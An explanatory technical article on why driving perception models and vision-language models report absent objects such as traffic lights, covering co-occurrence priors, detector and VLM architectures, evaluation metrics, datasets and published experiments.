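# False detections in autonomous driving caused by learned associations between cars, pedestrians and traffic lights

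## How a driving system can report an object that is not there

Autonomous vehicles use machine-learning models to find other road users, signs and signals in camera images. These models sometimes report an object that is not there. For example, a street might have cars parked along both sides and people crossing between them, but no traffic light. The model could still draw a box around a patch of brick wall and label it "traffic light".

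When a driving system reports a traffic light that is not there, a learned association is a likely cause. Cars, pedestrians and traffic lights often appear in the same picture, so a model trained on many street pictures can become more likely to report a traffic light when cars and pedestrians are present. A lamp on a wall or a smear of sunlight on the lens could produce the same bounding box, so the output alone is not enough to identify the cause.

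### From the camera to the planner

The long-established design for a self-driving car is a chain of separate modules. One finds the objects around the car, another predicts how they will move, and a planner chooses a path. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that errors pass down such a chain and can grow. The planner typically works from the list of objects, not the camera image, so it cannot check whether a reported traffic light is really a wall.

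*Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) describes how a car named IARA detects and responds to traffic lights. When a light on the car's map comes within 100 metres along its route, the detector processes the current camera frame, and the software projects the light's mapped position into the image with a sphere of 1.5 metres radius around it. The software discards every bounding box from the detector whose centre lies outside all the spheres, and takes the colour from the box closest to a mapped position. The car slows down for a red or yellow light and stops if necessary.

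On the street described above, IARA would ignore the wall because an accurate map has no light there. But this protection depends on an accurate map. If the software discards every box, it sets the light's state to "off", and the car also slows for that state. So if the city removed a light after the street was mapped, the car would still slow for it.

Five types of model matter for what follows, and a false traffic light looks different in each.

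| Model | Output | The false traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | The kinds of object in the picture, without locations | "Traffic light" appears on the list |
| Detector | Boxes, each with a class and a confidence score | A box on the wall |
| Segmentation model | A class for every pixel | A patch of wall pixels with the class "traffic light" |
| Vision-language model (VLM) | Text | "Yes" to the question "Is there a traffic light in the image?" |
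| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | A driving path or command | The car brakes, perhaps with no mention of a light |

A VLM has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which generates text from those numbers and the user's words. A VLA adds a part that produces actions. Hu and colleagues write a VLA as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (camera pictures, often with an instruction and the car's own speed), F is the VLM and H is the part that turns the VLM's result into an action a. The action can be a series of points for the car to drive through, values for steering, throttle and brake, or a command in words such as "turn left". In some designs the VLM only writes guidance for a separate planner, and a false traffic light may appear in that text. If the model goes straight from picture to action, it may never report the false light in words, and an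 engineer would have to infer the error from the car's braking.

### When an output counts as false

A detector gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score ranks the boxes, but it need not equal the probability that the object is there. The developer sets a threshold, and the system reports only the boxes that score at or above it. Suppose the detector mistakes part of a wall for a traffic light and gives that box a score of 0.31. With a threshold of 0.25, the system reports the false traffic light. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes it, but also removes any real traffic light that scored 0.4.

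A *false report* occurs when the system reports an object of some class where none is present. A *missed object* is one that is present but that the system does not report. Lowering the threshold generally reduces the number of missed objects but increases the number of false reports.

Both definitions need ground truth, which is a set of labels usually made by people, and a rule for matching outputs to those labels. The common rule for boxes sets a minimum, such as 0.5, for intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The rule affects the count, because under a strict overlap rule a real pedestrian reported slightly to one side counts as both a miss and a false report. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) instead used the distance between centres on the ground, because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small error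 in position can leave no overlap.

Intersection over union (IoU) scores segmentation models by pixel. It divides the number of correct pixels of a class by the sum of correct, false and missed pixels. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts et al., 2016) warns that large objects dominate this measure. A small traffic light that the model reports but that isn't there may barely change the score.

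Most of the evidence on false reports rests on the labels of five datasets:

- COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.
- ADE20K has a class for every pixel in general scenes, from roads and sidewalks to grass and sky; Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, worked with 140 of its classes.
- Cityscapes shows streets in 50 cities, mostly German, with fine pixel labels for 5,000 pictures and 30 classes, 19 of which count in its benchmark.
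- BDD100K, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, contains 100,000 driving videos from the United States, each 40 seconds long, with boxes for ten categories and pixel labels for 10,000 images.
- nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data and boxes for 23 classes.

COCO and ADE20K are general image collections, so we can only assume that results on them apply to driving. nuScenes is a driving dataset, but traffic lights are not among its 23 object classes, so its boxes cannot show whether a reported traffic light is false. Its map includes traffic lights, but *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that their positions are too inaccurate to use and takes boxes from another dataset, OpenLane-V2.

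### What can cause a false report

A model that has learned which objects usually appear together can report an absent object when its usual companions are in the picture. Suggestive evidence comes from POPE, a test that asks VLMs "Is there a … in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs. For questions about absent objects, the test chooses the objects at random, by how common they are in the dataset, or by how often they accompany the objects in the picture. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports results for 17 models. One of them, InternVL2.5-26B, wrongly answered "yes" to 60 of 1,500 questions about random absent objects, 229 about common ones and 361 about frequent companions. All 17 models made the fewest of these errors on random objects and the most on frequent companions.

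This suggests association but does not prove it. Much of the rise in errors already appears with objects that are common overall, not just with frequent companions. Frequent companions are also more likely than random objects to be in the picture but unlabelled. When Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the photographs, 2.2% of the supposedly absent companions were visible and another 7.3% were debatable, compared with 0.3% and 1.3% of the random objects. Missing labels could therefore explain at most about 140 of the 361 errors. The remaining errors still outnumber those for random objects by more than three to one.

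A simpler cause of error is that two objects look alike. *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2022) includes a description of a traffic-light detector as a sample of the documentation it proposes engineers keep. The description warns that the detector will probably miss a red traffic light close to vehicles because it will mistake the light for a tail light. The reverse error, reporting a tail light as a red traffic light, would be a false report rather than a miss, but the description does not list it or give an error rate. The description is written for offline analysis of street scenes and states that the method "Must NOT be used in autonomous driving".

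Vision-language models also confuse objects that look alike. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an example of a streetlamp confused with a traffic light, an error that remained after its correction method was applied. The paper cautions that such examples do not establish a mechanism.

A model can also make false detections when it encounters objects or places that were absent from its training data. A detector with a fixed list of classes has no class for a new kind of street furniture, so it may miss the object or assign it to an existing class. Adkins and colleagues expect that new objects may resemble traffic lights and cause new false reports, so they advise updating the training data regularly. This is a warning rather than a measured result, but Yu and colleagues found related evidence in road scenes. A segmentation model trained on Cityscapes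 labelled sky as building and handled highway signs poorly when they ran it on American streets. They wrote that differences in infrastructure between Germany and the United States were probably the cause.

A sensor fault adds something to the image that was never on the street, such as a flare or a band of corrupted pixels. In the closest documented case, *TLD* (2024), which introduces a dataset of vehicle lights, notes that the red cover of a tail light can reflect sunlight and make the lamp look lit when it is off. This is strictly an optical effect and not a fault, because the camera has recorded the scene correctly. Other sensors can sometimes catch errors of this kind because, as Caesar and colleagues note, cameras, lidar and radar fail under different conditions. Lidar could show that a lane is empty when the system reports a car there. It would help less with a traffic light reported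 on a wall, because the wall also returns a signal.

The last cause is an error in the labels. The model correctly reports a real object that the annotators overlooked, but the scoring counts the report as false. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four datasets. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes, by 40% in the COCO images they used and by 60% in KITTI, an older driving dataset from Karlsruhe. They then checked the apparent false reports of one detector, Grounding DINO, starting with the most confident. At the cut-off that best balanced label errors found against wasted checks, 57% of these reports on KITTI and 28% on Cityscapes pointed to a mistake in the labels.

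These large shares are a reason to be cautious about raw counts of false reports on road data. But most of the overlooked objects are small or hard to see clearly. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the number of missing boxes in KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961.

VLM tests have the same problem. *DASH* (2025) rechecked 137 apparently false "yes" answers by the model PaliGemma on POPE and found that 31 were ambiguous. Wrong labels can also hide false reports. Neuhaus and Hein found that the object was absent in 9.3% of the POPE questions whose official answer was "yes"; for instance, a scooter was labeled "motorcycle". A model that wrongly answered "yes" to such a question was marked correct. Correcting the labels almost doubled the number of false reports for most models in the random version of the test.

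### The test of cause

These causes can produce identical outputs, so attributing an error to a learned association requires an experiment. The error is due to association only if the system's report changes when the objects that usually accompany the reported object are altered and the image region where it was reported is left untouched.

Suppose a detector draws a traffic-light box on a wall in a street with no traffic light. To test whether the cars and pedestrians helped to produce the box, they can be erased from the image while that patch of wall is left unchanged. If the box disappears, they helped to produce it. If it stays, the wall should be checked more closely, because there may be a lamp on it. Classifiers and vision-language models (VLMs) don't give an object's location, so for them everything in the image except the cars and pedestrians has to stay the same.

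The POPE numbers do not meet this standard, because POPE changes the question but not the picture. Showing that a detector reports more false traffic lights on busy streets than on empty ones would not be enough either, because busy streets also have more lamps, signs and tail lights to confuse with a traffic light.

Removing an object from a picture can create a false report as well as eliminate one. Shetty and colleagues erased single objects from pictures, and in one street scene a segmentation model labelled part of the road as sidewalk only after the car was erased. If the report does not change, that is evidence only about the objects the experimenter changed. The box on the wall might remain after every car and pedestrian is removed and still depend on the crosswalk.

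The tail-light warning has two possible explanations. A model may confuse tail lights with traffic lights because both are red and small. But the warning concerns red lights *near vehicles*, so a model could also have learned that a red glow beside a car is usually part of the car. Erasing the car and leaving the traffic light untouched would distinguish between these explanations, which is why the test is worth the effort. Adkins and colleagues suggest something similar as a remedy, finding the cars first and masking them, but they report no results from it.

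If that second explanation is right, context has caused a miss. The same reliance on context that produces false detections can also cause misses, because the model has less evidence for an object when the things that usually accompany it are absent. Shetty and colleagues found that their classifier often failed to recognise a keyboard with no monitor nearby. This dependence varies a good deal between classes. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) found that masking the people in COCO pictures strongly affected a detector's accuracy on snowboards and baseball bats, while detectors found some other classes accurately without their usual companions.

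For detectors, misses may even be the bigger effect. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved single objects from COCO pictures onto new backgrounds and ran five detectors with a reporting threshold of 0.25. Depending on the detector, misses rose by 90% to 227% and false reports fell by 33% to 61%. Lowering the threshold recovered only some of the missed objects, because in many cases the detector had not proposed a box for the object at any score.

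The fall in false reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zlotnikov and colleagues deliberately chose backgrounds with no detectable objects. The one transplanted object was therefore the only object that could have prompted a false report. By contrast, the average labelled frame in nuScenes has 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians.

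## How models learn which road objects appear together

*Co-occurrence* is the appearance of two or more kinds of object in the same picture. Cars and pedestrians are evidence for a traffic light only if the three appear together more often than they would by chance. If this pattern is in the training pictures and helps the model give correct answers, the model will tend to learn it without anyone programming it to.

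### Measures of co-occurrence

The simplest measure is conditional frequency. Of all the pictures that contain a car and a pedestrian, it gives the share that also contain a traffic light:

P(light | car and pedestrian) = pictures with all three ÷ pictures with a car and a pedestrian

In the training pictures of COCO, P(person | baseball glove), the probability of a person given a baseball glove, is 99.0%, according to Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Deployment Prior Injection for Run-time Calibratable Object Detection*. The reverse, P(baseball glove | person), rounds to zero in the table that Cao, Du and colleagues (2021) published with *CaT*, because most people in photographs are not playing baseball. A glove is therefore much stronger evidence for a person than a person is for a glove.

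A high conditional frequency can also be uninformative. If 60% of pictures with cars contain a traffic light, but so do 60% of all pictures, then the cars add nothing. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the conditional frequency with the overall one:

PMI(light, car) = log [ P(light and car) ÷ (P(light) × P(car)) ] = log [ P(light | car) ÷ P(light) ]

PMI is zero when the two classes are independent, positive when they appear together more often than by chance, and negative when less often. Replacing "car" with "car and pedestrian" gives the measure for all three classes.

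In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) divided PMI by −log P(light and car), or the equivalent for other pairs. The result always lies between −1 and 1, which makes rare and common classes easier to compare. In COCO, toasters score high with microwaves and low with cars, and they never appear in the same picture as giraffes.

None of these measures accounts for how many objects of each class a picture contains. *Seeing without Looking* (2019), a paper on using context to adjust a detector's confidence scores, instead used the average number of objects of one class in pictures that contain another. A junction with eight traffic lights counts for more than a street with one under that measure, whereas the two count equally under PMI.

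### Figures for cars, pedestrians and traffic lights

No one seems to have published a value of P(light | car and pedestrian) for any driving dataset. The closest published figures are the numbers of pictures containing each class in BDD100K, the American dataset by Yu and colleagues. Of its 100,000 pictures, 79,863 have public labels.

| Class | Labelled pictures that contain it | Share |
|---|---|---|
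| Car | 78,951 | 98.9% |
| Traffic light | 44,890 | 56.2% |
| Person | 25,296 | 31.7% |

Only 912 labelled pictures in BDD100K have no car, so at least 43,978 of the pictures with a traffic light also have a car. P(light | car) must therefore lie between 55.7% and 56.9%. The overall frequency of lights is 56.2%, so the PMI is almost exactly zero. The presence of a car gives almost no information about traffic lights because nearly every picture has a car. The number of cars and their arrangement, such as a queue facing the camera, could still be informative.

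The counts for each class don't show how often pedestrians appear with traffic lights. The pictures with people and the pictures with traffic lights could overlap completely or not at all. A table of counts for each pair of classes would show this overlap, but not how many pictures contain cars, pedestrians and traffic lights together. The labels are public, so a developer can count those pictures directly.

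Other driving datasets offer less information about which objects appear together. *CAR* (2021) lists 10,237 traffic lights, 17,994 people and 27,155 cars in Cityscapes, but these totals don't show which objects appeared in the same image. In KITTI, Cao and colleagues report that about half of the images with a pedestrian also contain a car, and about a fifth of the images with a car also contain a pedestrian. KITTI's object classes do not include traffic lights.

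The general images in COCO show a different pattern from BDD100K. In the COCO table by Cao and colleagues, about 20% of pictures with a car also contain a traffic light. About 60% of pictures with a traffic light contain a car, and about 60% contain a person. The table's rounded values imply that traffic lights appear in fewer than 10% of all COCO pictures, and that they are at least one and a half times as frequent in pictures with a car as in COCO overall. A model first trained on COCO could therefore learn a link from cars to traffic lights that it would be unlikely to learn from BDD100K. Experiments would be needed to show whether later training on street pictures removes this link.

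One paper, *Context-Aware Scene Understanding* (Pichappan, 2026), gives figures for roads, but they are not usable. It reports that in nuImages, a companion dataset to nuScenes, P(pedestrian | traffic light) is 0.55, compared with 0.34 for pedestrians overall, and P(traffic light | crosswalk) is 0.72. These figures cannot come from the nuImages labels, because the 25 classes listed by Dataset Ninja, a website that publishes statistics on public datasets, include no traffic light, crosswalk or sidewalk. The paper's table also has symbols in place of image counts, and it gives a pedestrian frequency of 0.68 for sidewalks, while the text gives 0.70.

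Any true value would hold for only one dataset. Yu and colleagues counted 1.2 people per picture in BDD100K and 7.0 in Cityscapes, partly because BDD100K includes scenes outside cities. A pedestrian is therefore a more distinctive sight in BDD100K than in Cityscapes.

### Why training rewards context

Suppose a model has to judge whether a picture contains a traffic light. Call the appearance of some bright patch *a* and the rest of the scene *s*. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a light as a product:

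P(light | a, s) ÷ P(no light | a, s) = [ P(a | light, s) ÷ P(a | no light, s) ] × [ P(light | s) ÷ P(no light | s) ]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of a light = evidence from appearance + prior log-odds given the scene

The first term is large when the patch looks much more like a traffic light than like anything else. The second depends only on the scene, so it includes the effect of co-occurrence. The two terms are not perfectly separate, since busy streets also contain more objects that resemble traffic lights. Because the terms are added, a model can report a traffic light on weak visual evidence if the second term is large enough.

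Training pushes a model towards this sum. The usual training penalty for classification, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is correct, given everything in the picture. A model that ignored the scene would therefore have a higher average penalty when the scene was informative.

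In an example with invented numbers, traffic lights appear in 10% of all frames but in 60% of frames with cars and pedestrians. The camera records a vague shape that is twice as likely to appear when there is a light as when there isn't.

- If the model ignores the scene, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The shape doubles them to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%.
- If the model uses the scene, and there are cars and pedestrians in it, the prior odds are 3 to 2. The shape doubles them to 3 to 1, which is 75%.

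With a threshold of 50%, only the model that uses the scene reports a light, even though the shape is the same for both models. Its prior of 60% is already above the threshold, so it would report a light unless the visual evidence pointed clearly against one. For the model that ignores the scene to reach 50%, the shape would have to be nine times as likely with a light present as without one.

To see how this affects the errors, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 frames have cars and pedestrians, and that the vague shape appears in 20% of frames with a traffic light and 10% of frames without one. We consider only the frames where the shape appears.

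| Frames | Total | With the vague shape | Reports, ignoring the scene | Reports, using the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians, light | 600 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Cars and pedestrians, no light | 400 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Other frames, light | 400 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Other frames, no light | 8,600 | 860 | 0 | 0 |

The model that ignores the scene detects nothing, so it misses all 200 lights. The model that uses the scene misses 80 and makes 40 false detections. Using the scene therefore reduces total errors from 200 to 120 and the average training penalty from 0.47 to 0.33.

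But false reports have risen from 0 to 40, all in frames with cars and pedestrians but no traffic light, such as those at unsignalled crossings. The model makes a false report in one in ten of those 400 frames and in none of the 8,600 quieter frames without a light. An average over the whole dataset would show only the improvement. A car whose daily route includes several unsignalled crossings would make false reports far more often than the dataset average.

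The numbers are different for a detector because it scores each candidate box separately, and any particular patch of wall is very unlikely to be a traffic light. But the sum has the same form, and the scene can still change the score. The scene should affect the scores of small objects most, since fewer pixels usually mean weaker evidence from appearance. The average labelled traffic light in BDD100K covers 0.06% of the image, compared with 0.33% for a person and 1.04% for a car.

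The benefit of context also depends on whether the scenes a model processes after training resemble those it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues describe the relations between objects in the training data as a useful prior if they persist and a harmful bias if they change. In their example, bicycles often appear with people on a road but not in a shop. For traffic lights, moving from a city with signals at most crossings to a town with few would be such a change.

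### Evidence from current models

In general images, models do depend on co-occurrence. Gairola and colleagues tested models on COCO pictures in which an object appears with its most typical companions and on pictures in which it appears with its least typical ones. All the kinds of model they tested did worse with atypical companions. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for one version of the detector Co-DINO to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, although scores for detectors and classifiers are not directly comparable. More training data did not solve the problem. OpenCLIP learned from about 2 billion pairs of pictures and text, but its gap was wider than the 9.5 points of CLIP, which learned from 400 million.

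Objects in unusual combinations might be harder to recognize for other reasons, such as being smaller or partly hidden. To test this, Gairola and colleagues generated artificial images that showed an object either alone or with things that never appear alongside it in the COCO dataset. People asked to list what they could identify named the object in 98.3% of the images where it was alone and 97.3% of the images with unusual combinations. A classifier built on the vision model DINOv3 identified it in 98.0% and 67.0%, respectively. The objects were plainly visible, so the unusual combinations are the most likely reason for the classifier's drop.

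However, these errors are missed detections, and the scenes do not show roads. The experiment does not measure how often a model reports an absent object because the objects that usually appear with it are present.

### How context reaches a single box

Cars elsewhere in a picture can affect the score of a box drawn around a patch of wall, even though two-stage detectors, a common type, appear to score each box separately. A two-stage detector turns the picture into a grid of features, proposes candidate boxes, cuts out the features inside each box and classifies them.

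The features inside the box, however, already depend on pixels outside it. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions from the layer before, so the area of the picture that can affect one position, its *receptive field*, grows with every layer. In a deep network it can be several hundred pixels wide, while the average traffic light in BDD100K is only 26 pixels tall. Features from a box of that size can therefore contain information about the road below the light, the car beside it and the people on the crossing.

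Transformer detectors connect different parts of an image more directly. They use *self-attention*, which updates the features at each position with a weighted average of features from other positions. The model learns how to set the weights. In a single step, the features for a patch of wall can incorporate information from a pedestrian on the far side of the picture. Zhou and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the score for "baseball glove" in DETR, an early transformer detector, and the map showed the shape of the person. This suggests that DETR uses the person as evidence for the glove, though they did not test this by erasing the person.

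Zhou and colleagues then built a detector that takes the table of conditional frequencies as an input along with the image. An operator could lower P(light | pedestrian) for a town with few signals without retraining the model. If nobody knows the local frequencies, the software estimates them from its own detections. This risks feedback, because falsely detected traffic lights near pedestrians would strengthen the association that produced them. Zhou and colleagues recognise that wrong detections could distort the estimate, so they give more weight to confident ones, but this would not stop a false detection made with high confidence.

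Context affects a detection's final score, and Zlotnikov and colleagues found, for missed objects, that it can also affect whether the detector proposes a box at all. Busy surroundings can presumably cause false detections in both ways, by producing an extra candidate box or raising the score of a doubtful one. Vision-language models can also report absent objects because of language priors, the tendency to give an answer that is likely from the words alone.

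### A detector that adds co-occurrence on purpose

Some engineers try to strengthen a detector's use of co-occurrence. *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, June 2026) presents a two-stage detector called Context-Centric Feature Fusion. The detector adds two routes for context, and its equations show how a car can affect the score of a wall.

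The first addition is attention between candidate boxes. The detector describes each candidate *i* by a list of numbers, rᵢ. It multiplies rᵢ by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then computes how much candidate *i* should draw on each candidate *j*:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ ÷ √d)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The weights αᵢⱼ for one candidate add up to 1, and cᵢ is the weighted average of all the candidates' values, including its own. The detector multiplies cᵢ by another learned matrix W and adds the result to the original description, so r′ᵢ = rᵢ + W cᵢ. If candidate *i* is the patch of wall and the weights on nearby cars are large, part of the wall's description now comes from the cars.

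The second addition is a single summary of the scene. The detector takes the K most confident candidates, with K set to 32 or 64, scores each one and averages them:

sₖ = u · σ(G r′ₖ)

βₖ = exp(sₖ) ÷ Σₘ exp(sₘ)

g = Σₖ βₖ r′ₖ

The model learns G and u, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. One variant adds a term to sₖ for the position and size of the box because, for example, traffic lights are often in the upper part of a picture. A small network then combines rᵢ, cᵢ and g, and the detector classifies the result.

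Every candidate receives the same g, so a pedestrian detected with high confidence anywhere in the frame can shift the score of every other box. Because the selection uses confidence, not ground truth, a false box with a high score can also enter the summary and affect the rest.

Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo tested the detector on road scenes, using average precision (AP) as their main measure. For each class, they ranked the detector's boxes by confidence and averaged the share that were correct as the detector found more of the real objects. They then took the mean over classes. They also reported AP for contextual pairs of objects and a consistency score that compares class co-occurrence in the output with that in the labels.

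| Measure | BDD100K, baseline | BDD100K, with context | Cityscapes, baseline | Cityscapes, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 31.02 | 32.95 | 36.44 | 35.47 |
| AP, small objects | 12.12 | 14.73 | 12.03 | 11.19 |
| AP, medium objects | 32.08 | 35.88 | 34.68 | 34.99 |
| AP for contextual pairs | 0.408 | 0.488 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
| Consistency score | 0.952 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.973 |

On BDD100K, the added context improved every measure in the table, with the largest gains for contextual pairs. On Cityscapes, however, overall AP fell by about one point, and AP also fell for small objects, which should include most traffic lights. All four versions of the context modules scored below the plain detector on Cityscapes, including the one with the position term, which scored 35.51. Cityscapes has far fewer training images, so the 5.38 million extra parameters may have caused overfitting, but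 the experiments do not test this.

Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo did not measure false reports in context-without-object images, which for a traffic light means pictures with cars and pedestrians but no light. AP counts false boxes but pools them over all pictures, so a detector could gain AP by recovering faint lights at ordinary junctions while reporting more nonexistent lights at unsignalled crossings, as in the invented example. The consistency score could also look good despite these errors, because it compares overall frequencies, and false lights in some pictures can make up for missed lights in others.

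The missing test could use existing images from BDD100K. By the class counts above, at least 34,061 of its labelled images contain a car but no labelled traffic light. Running both detectors at the same confidence threshold on those images that also contain a pedestrian would show whether the added context increases false traffic light detections. Someone would have to check whether any apparent errors are real lights that were never labelled.

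### Missing bicycle parts

An older experiment shows how poorly AP can reflect false detections. For *Hallucination In Object Detection*, Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) created DelftBikes, a dataset of 10,000 bicycle photographs with 22 parts labelled in each, such as the saddle, the bell and the wheels. If a part was missing, they drew a box where it would most likely have been.

They trained three detectors that were well established at the time, using only the parts that were present, and ran them on 2,000 other photographs. The table shows the share of missing parts that each detector reported, first anywhere in the picture and then with a box whose IoU with the expected position was at least 0.5.

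| Detector | Missing parts reported anywhere | Missing parts reported at the expected position |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 32% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 79% | about 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 77% | about 20% |

In some photographs, a detector drew a box around a front wheel that was not there. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet had similar AP, but RetinaNet falsely detected more than twice as many missing parts. This may be partly because RetinaNet detected more parts overall, since it also found 99% of the parts that were present, against 92% for Faster R-CNN. Kayhan and colleagues point out that false boxes with low confidence have little effect on mean AP, and think this is why researchers had largely ignored the problem.

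They proposed a different score. Let R₁ be the share of present parts that the detector finds and R₀ the share of missing parts that it reports:

F = (1 + β²) R₁ (1 − R₀) ÷ (β² (1 − R₀) + R₁)

They set β to 0.1 to penalize reporting a missing part as present much more heavily than overlooking a part that was there. For this comparison, they required an IoU of 0.5 for present parts but only 0.1 for missing ones. Faster R-CNN scored 0.72, RetinaNet 0.38 and YOLOv3 0.36, a difference that AP had not shown.

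The percentages somewhat overstate the false detections because "missing" parts included both absent parts and parts hidden by something else, which could still be partly visible. About 40% of the missing parts were hidden. *VIPriors 2* (2022), which reused DelftBikes for a competition, counted hidden parts as available and scored detectors on finding them, so a detection that was an error in the original study could be correct in the competition.

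The cause is also uncertain. *VIPriors 2* warns that context and location biases in the dataset can lead to false positives, but the two are hard to separate in the photographs because the bicycles stand in similar poses at similar places in the image. A detector might report an absent saddle because there is a frame and seat post below it, or because saddles in the training pictures were nearly always in that part of the image. Erasing the rest of the bicycle would help distinguish these explanations, but Kayhan and colleagues left the role of context to future work. Position alone could also have raised the score for a traffic light reported high on a wall.

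## Why vision-language models name road objects they do not see

A detector learns from pictures which objects appear together. A VLM can learn this from text too, because it contains a language model trained on large amounts of writing, where words such as "crosswalk" and "traffic light" often occur close together. This association can lead it to report a traffic light that is not there. The user's question, which a detector does not receive, can add to the effect, because asking what colour the traffic light is implies that there is one.

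### From the picture to the answer

Most open VLMs have the same three parts, as Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025):

1. An *image encoder* cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers, its features. The encoder is usually similar to CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text.
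2. A *projector* converts the features into the form in which the language model receives words.
3. The language model, or *decoder*, takes the converted features and the question and writes the answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.

At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here v is the picture, x is the question and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the answer so far. Each can make the words "traffic light" more likely to come next, even when the street has none.

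The surroundings in a picture can lead a vision-language model to name an object that isn't there. The model's encoder, like a transformer detector, uses self-attention, so the features for a patch of wall can include information about the cars and people around it. If most busy crossings in the encoder's training pictures had traffic lights, the features of a crossing without one may be much like those of a crossing with one. The decoder receives only the features, so it cannot check them against the pixels.

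A vision-language model may name an object that is not in the image because the question presupposes it or because the text generated so far makes it likely. Once the decoder has written "a busy intersection with", the words "traffic lights" are a likely continuation whatever the image shows, which is an example of a language prior.

The language model affects accuracy even when the question is simply whether an object is present. Theodoridis and colleagues tested two versions of the Ovis2 model that have the same image encoder but language models of different sizes. They asked both whether any pedestrians were crossing a simulated road. The version with the larger language model answered correctly 71.5% of the time, and the version with the smaller one 33.6%. The comparison shows that models with the same image encoder can give different answers, but it does not show exactly where the errors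 arise, because the projectors also differed slightly.

### Does the encoder register that an object is absent?

If the encoder registers that there is no traffic light and the model still reports one, the error must arise later, in the projector or the decoder. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, looked for this pattern in LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023. They took the POPE questions about random objects that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, all on COCO photographs, and ran the pictures through its CLIP encoder alone. They also encoded the text "A photo of a [object]" and computed the cosine similarity between the picture's numbers, p, and the text's numbers, t:

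similarity = (p · t) ÷ (|p| |t|)

Ren and colleagues treated a high similarity as a sign that the object was present. This test was right in 83% of the cases the full model got wrong. They concluded that the encoder can detect whether an object is present and that the errors come mainly from the decoder's language priors.

For false reports, their figures do not support that conclusion. The wrong answers included misses as well as false reports, and the accuracy, precision and recall they published imply this breakdown of every 100 wrong answers:

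| | Encoder test: present | Encoder test: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, but LLaVA-1.5 missed it | 80 | 1 |
| Object absent, but LLaVA-1.5 reported it | 16 | 3 |

About 82 of the 100 errors were misses, so a test that always returned "present" would have been right on about 82% of them. Where LLaVA-1.5 had reported an object that was not there, the encoder test made the same mistake in about 85% of cases.

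This does not prove that the encoder caused the errors either. The result depends on the similarity cut-off for counting an object as "present", and a cut-off that was too low would produce the same pattern. A more informative test would compare the absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 reported as present with those it correctly reported as absent. If similarity was higher for the first group, the encoder probably contributed to the errors.

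Ren and colleagues also compared the decoder's probabilities with the picture, pₘ, and without it, pᵤ. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

D(pₘ ‖ pᵤ) = Σ pₘ(y) log [ pₘ(y) ÷ pᵤ(y) ]

The divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the picture had changed the wrong answers less. A strong language prior would explain this, but so would an unclear picture, because under Bayes' rule the answer stays close to the prior when the evidence from appearance is weak.

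Their correction method, also called NoLan, reduces the influence of the text-only answer. The decoder gives each possible token a score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If lₘ is the score with the picture and lᵤ the score without it, the method uses

adjusted score = lₘ + α (lₘ − lᵤ)

The simpler version sets α to 1. The other version raises α when the two sets of probabilities are similar.

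Suppose a model with access to the picture scores "yes" 0.5 higher than "no", which gives "yes" a probability of 62%. Without the picture, "yes" leads by 1.3. The picture therefore reduces the lead, but not enough to change the answer. With α = 1, the adjusted lead is 0.5 + (0.5 − 1.3) = −0.3, so the probability of "yes" falls to 43% and "no" becomes more likely.

The published scores for LLaVA-1.5 imply that the simpler version reduced false "yes" answers from roughly 220 to 145 out of 1,500 for objects that often appear alongside those in the image, and from about 90 to 40 for random objects. The model also missed fewer objects that were present, so it was not just answering "no" more often.

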